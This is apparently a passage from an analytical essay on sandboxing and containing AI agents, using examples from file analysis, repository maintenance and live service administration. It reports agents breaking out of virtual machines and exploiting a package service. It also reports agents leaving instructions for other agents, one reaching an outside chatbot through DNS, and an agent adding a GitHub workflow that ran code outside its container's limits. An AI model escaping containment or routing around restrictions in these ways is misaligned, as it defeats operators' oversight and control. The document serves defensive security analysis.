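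The better argument for the sandbox is that it isn't subject to fatigue and applies the same restrictions to the five-hundredth command as to the first. Anthropic gives no figures on whether harmful incidents became rarer.

Experienced users turn on automatic approval about twice as often as new ones, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to watch the work as a whole and step in when it goes wrong. This may be a better use of their attention, but they have to notice the problem in time, which is harder when an agent writes long scripts or when several agents work at once.

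Replacing the person with a model, as in auto mode, doesn't remove the need for a boundary either. Willison reported in August 2026 that security researcher Johann Rehberger had an attack on auto mode that Rehberger said worked 80% of the time. Both recommend running unattended agents in a sandbox with restricted network access and no valuable credentials.

### Hidden from the company's own security software

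Many companies install endpoint detection and response software on employees' computers to monitor programs and files for signs of an attack. This software normally runs on the main operating system. When companies evaluated Cowork, their security teams found that the software couldn't inspect activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, which appeared only as a single opaque process, the hypervisor.

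Anthropic lets administrators retrieve Cowork's event logs afterwards, which can help a company investigate a leak. It acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring, which might let somebody stop the leak.

The loss of visibility inside the virtual machine is easy to overstate, because security software on the main system would also have had a semantic gap. It might have recognised an attempt to take over the virtual machine's kernel, but probably not an ordinary upload of the wrong file. Still, isolation is supposed to protect against failures elsewhere, and an operator who can't see inside the virtual machine may not notice when a failure begins.

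### Can a sandbox contain a highly capable agent?

So far, the argument has assumed that the boundary holds. By autumn 2026, security specialists disagreed about how far anyone could rely on that.

Schneier's short answer in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) was "It won't work". He quoted a tester who had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber could break out of an off-the-shelf virtual machine, and who blamed the amount of code the agent could attack. Even a virtual display adds to that code. A reader posted a longer passage from the tester under the article, which reported that the same agent froze a machine running Firecracker, a much smaller system designed for security, but did not escape. The tester thought it might have escaped with more time, and recommended least privilege, active monitoring, time limits and a fresh environment for each use.

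Both sides could cite the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher quoted by Willison, believed that an open model from 2025 could have done the same with the right harness. He thought people were surprised only because they assumed "OpenAI has sounder sandboxes".

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, tried to settle the argument in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026), which describes both impressive attacks and poor defence. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the package service, their only permitted route to the network. But an OpenAI team had noticed an agent posting messages there in late May and did nothing. OpenAI acted in early July, after the traffic crashed the service, and then rebuilt the service without patching a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. Green thinks the known incidents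 may be "just the tip of the iceberg". He adds that in September OpenAI paused training of a newer model after an agent used DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to reach an outside chatbot.

Green also raises a danger that isolating each agent more strongly would not remove. Agents in separate sandboxes had left instructions for one another in the shared package service, and those instructions changed what the recipients did. Green argues that the same conditions exist among personal agents connected by email, Slack and shared documents, and that they are enough for a worm, a program that spreads by itself. Such a worm would not need to escape a sandbox, because an email agent has to read and send messages. Nobody had seen one in the wild when Green wrote.

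*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* answers the pessimists directly. The paper argues that the OpenAI failures show incomplete mediation, excess privilege and uncontrolled information flow, and "do not establish that system-level containment is inherently ineffective". It sees three advantages in explicit policies. People can explain a decision by pointing to a rule, and they can check the rules and the enforcing code against a specification. They can also tighten a policy without losing earlier protection. If A is the set of permitted actions and an operator narrows it to B, then

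B ⊆ A

and everything that A excluded is still excluded, provided that the rules keep their meaning and the monitor enforces them correctly. Retraining a model offers no such assurance.

The reply is logically sound, but anyone could make it after any escape, because every escape means that some path lacked an effective check. An operator needs to know whether complete mediation is achievable for a particular system. The paper concedes that this is difficult when containment depends on large, general-purpose services. A package service has many functions, and the agents needed only one weak route through it. A container with no network connection has far fewer routes to check, although its kernel can still have flaws.

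The dispute is narrower than it first appears, because Schneier objects to ordinary virtual machines, while the paper defends well-built systems that few operators have. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, also look for a middle ground between cybersecurity specialists and AI safety researchers, who have largely treated the incidents as a crisis of alignment. Sabin (2026), in *Forget the sandbox*, reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called for contained systems with "limits we can test". It makes sense for an operator to test the boundary against a capable agent, and to put as little as possible within the agent's reach in case the boundary fails.

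### Analysing a file offline

The easiest case for a coarse boundary is a program that turns a table of data into a summary. AI Engineer's *sandboxes and execution isolation* uses this example to show that even a small task can affect much more than its own data. Installing a package may run unknown code, a writable host folder exposes real files, and inherited credentials let the program contact other services. Unlimited output or processes can use up a shared machine's resources.

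An operator can close each of these routes without a rule about summaries. The operator runs the program in a container that has a copy of the table, the necessary libraries, and limits on time and memory, but no credentials or network access. When the program finishes, the operator keeps the result and deletes everything else. Even if the table is confidential and contains a prompt injection, code inside the container can't send the table anywhere.

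The boundary also has to cover the agent's other tools. If the loop runs outside the boundary and can search the web, a hijacked model could put part of the table in a search query. If the model runs on another company's servers, that company receives whatever the model reads. The summary can also be wrong, and no sandbox can detect that. The user should open the result in a program that won't run anything hidden in it.

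For this job, a strong container and a closed network are enough to prevent nearly every problem except a bad answer. The policy language can be very simple because the job needs almost no authority.

### Maintaining a repository

An agent that maintains a software project has to edit code, download packages, run tests and send its changes to a site such as GitHub. Isolation still provides much of the protection. The agent can work on a temporary copy of the project, with an access token that works only for that project. Developers can undo most bad edits using Git's history, and they can review one finished change instead of approving a hundred commands.

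But uploading is part of the job, and the API key leak shows that an upload can do harm that Git's history can't undo. A reviewer may also miss a back door. Network access for packages is also a weakness, because a registry may accept uploads as well as downloads.

Write access to a repository can also let an agent use other computers. Willison asked Claude Fable 5, running in a hosted version of Claude Code, to test some sandboxing software, but its container lacked a hardware feature that the software needed. The agent added a temporary workflow to the repository that made GitHub run the tests on GitHub's own machines, and planned to remove the workflow in the last change. Willison was pleased, but the container's restrictions no longer applied to the code being tested.

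An operator therefore needs some rules expressed in terms of repository actions. For example, the agent might be allowed to propose changes but not merge them, and to edit source code but not the workflows that GitHub runs. These rules are still fairly coarse, and the hosting site can enforce many of them. The operator also needs to track where any secrets in the files go or, more simply, remove them before the agent starts.

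### Administering a live service

An agent that runs an online shop may have to restart servers, correct customers' orders and pay refunds. The most important effects of its actions happen outside the sandbox, through credentials the operator gave it on purpose. A virtual machine protects the computer the agent runs on, but it can't prevent a refund to the wrong customer.

CoSAI recommends tying each action to a principal, an action, a resource and a condition, and allowing authority to shrink but not grow when one agent delegates to another. For the shop, a rule might let the agent refund this customer's order, up to the amount paid, while a support request is open. No list of network destinations can express this rule, which is close to the one the gym's booking system needed.

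Some coarse methods still help. An agent that only diagnoses faults can have read-only access, and Anthropic says this makes it suitable for much wider use than an agent that can change a live system. Read access can still expose customers' data, so its network access has to stay restricted. A delay before deletion gives people time to object, but a delay before restarting a broken server prolongs the fault. Nobody can reliably take back a payment or an email to ten thousand customers.

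Much of the work around these actions requires no permission to act on live systems. The agent can examine copied logs in an isolated container, prepare a repair and test it on a copy of the service. A separate tool can then check the specific change and apply it with a token for that one server. The operator then has to write detailed rules for only a few actions, though these are the ones where mistakes do the most harm.
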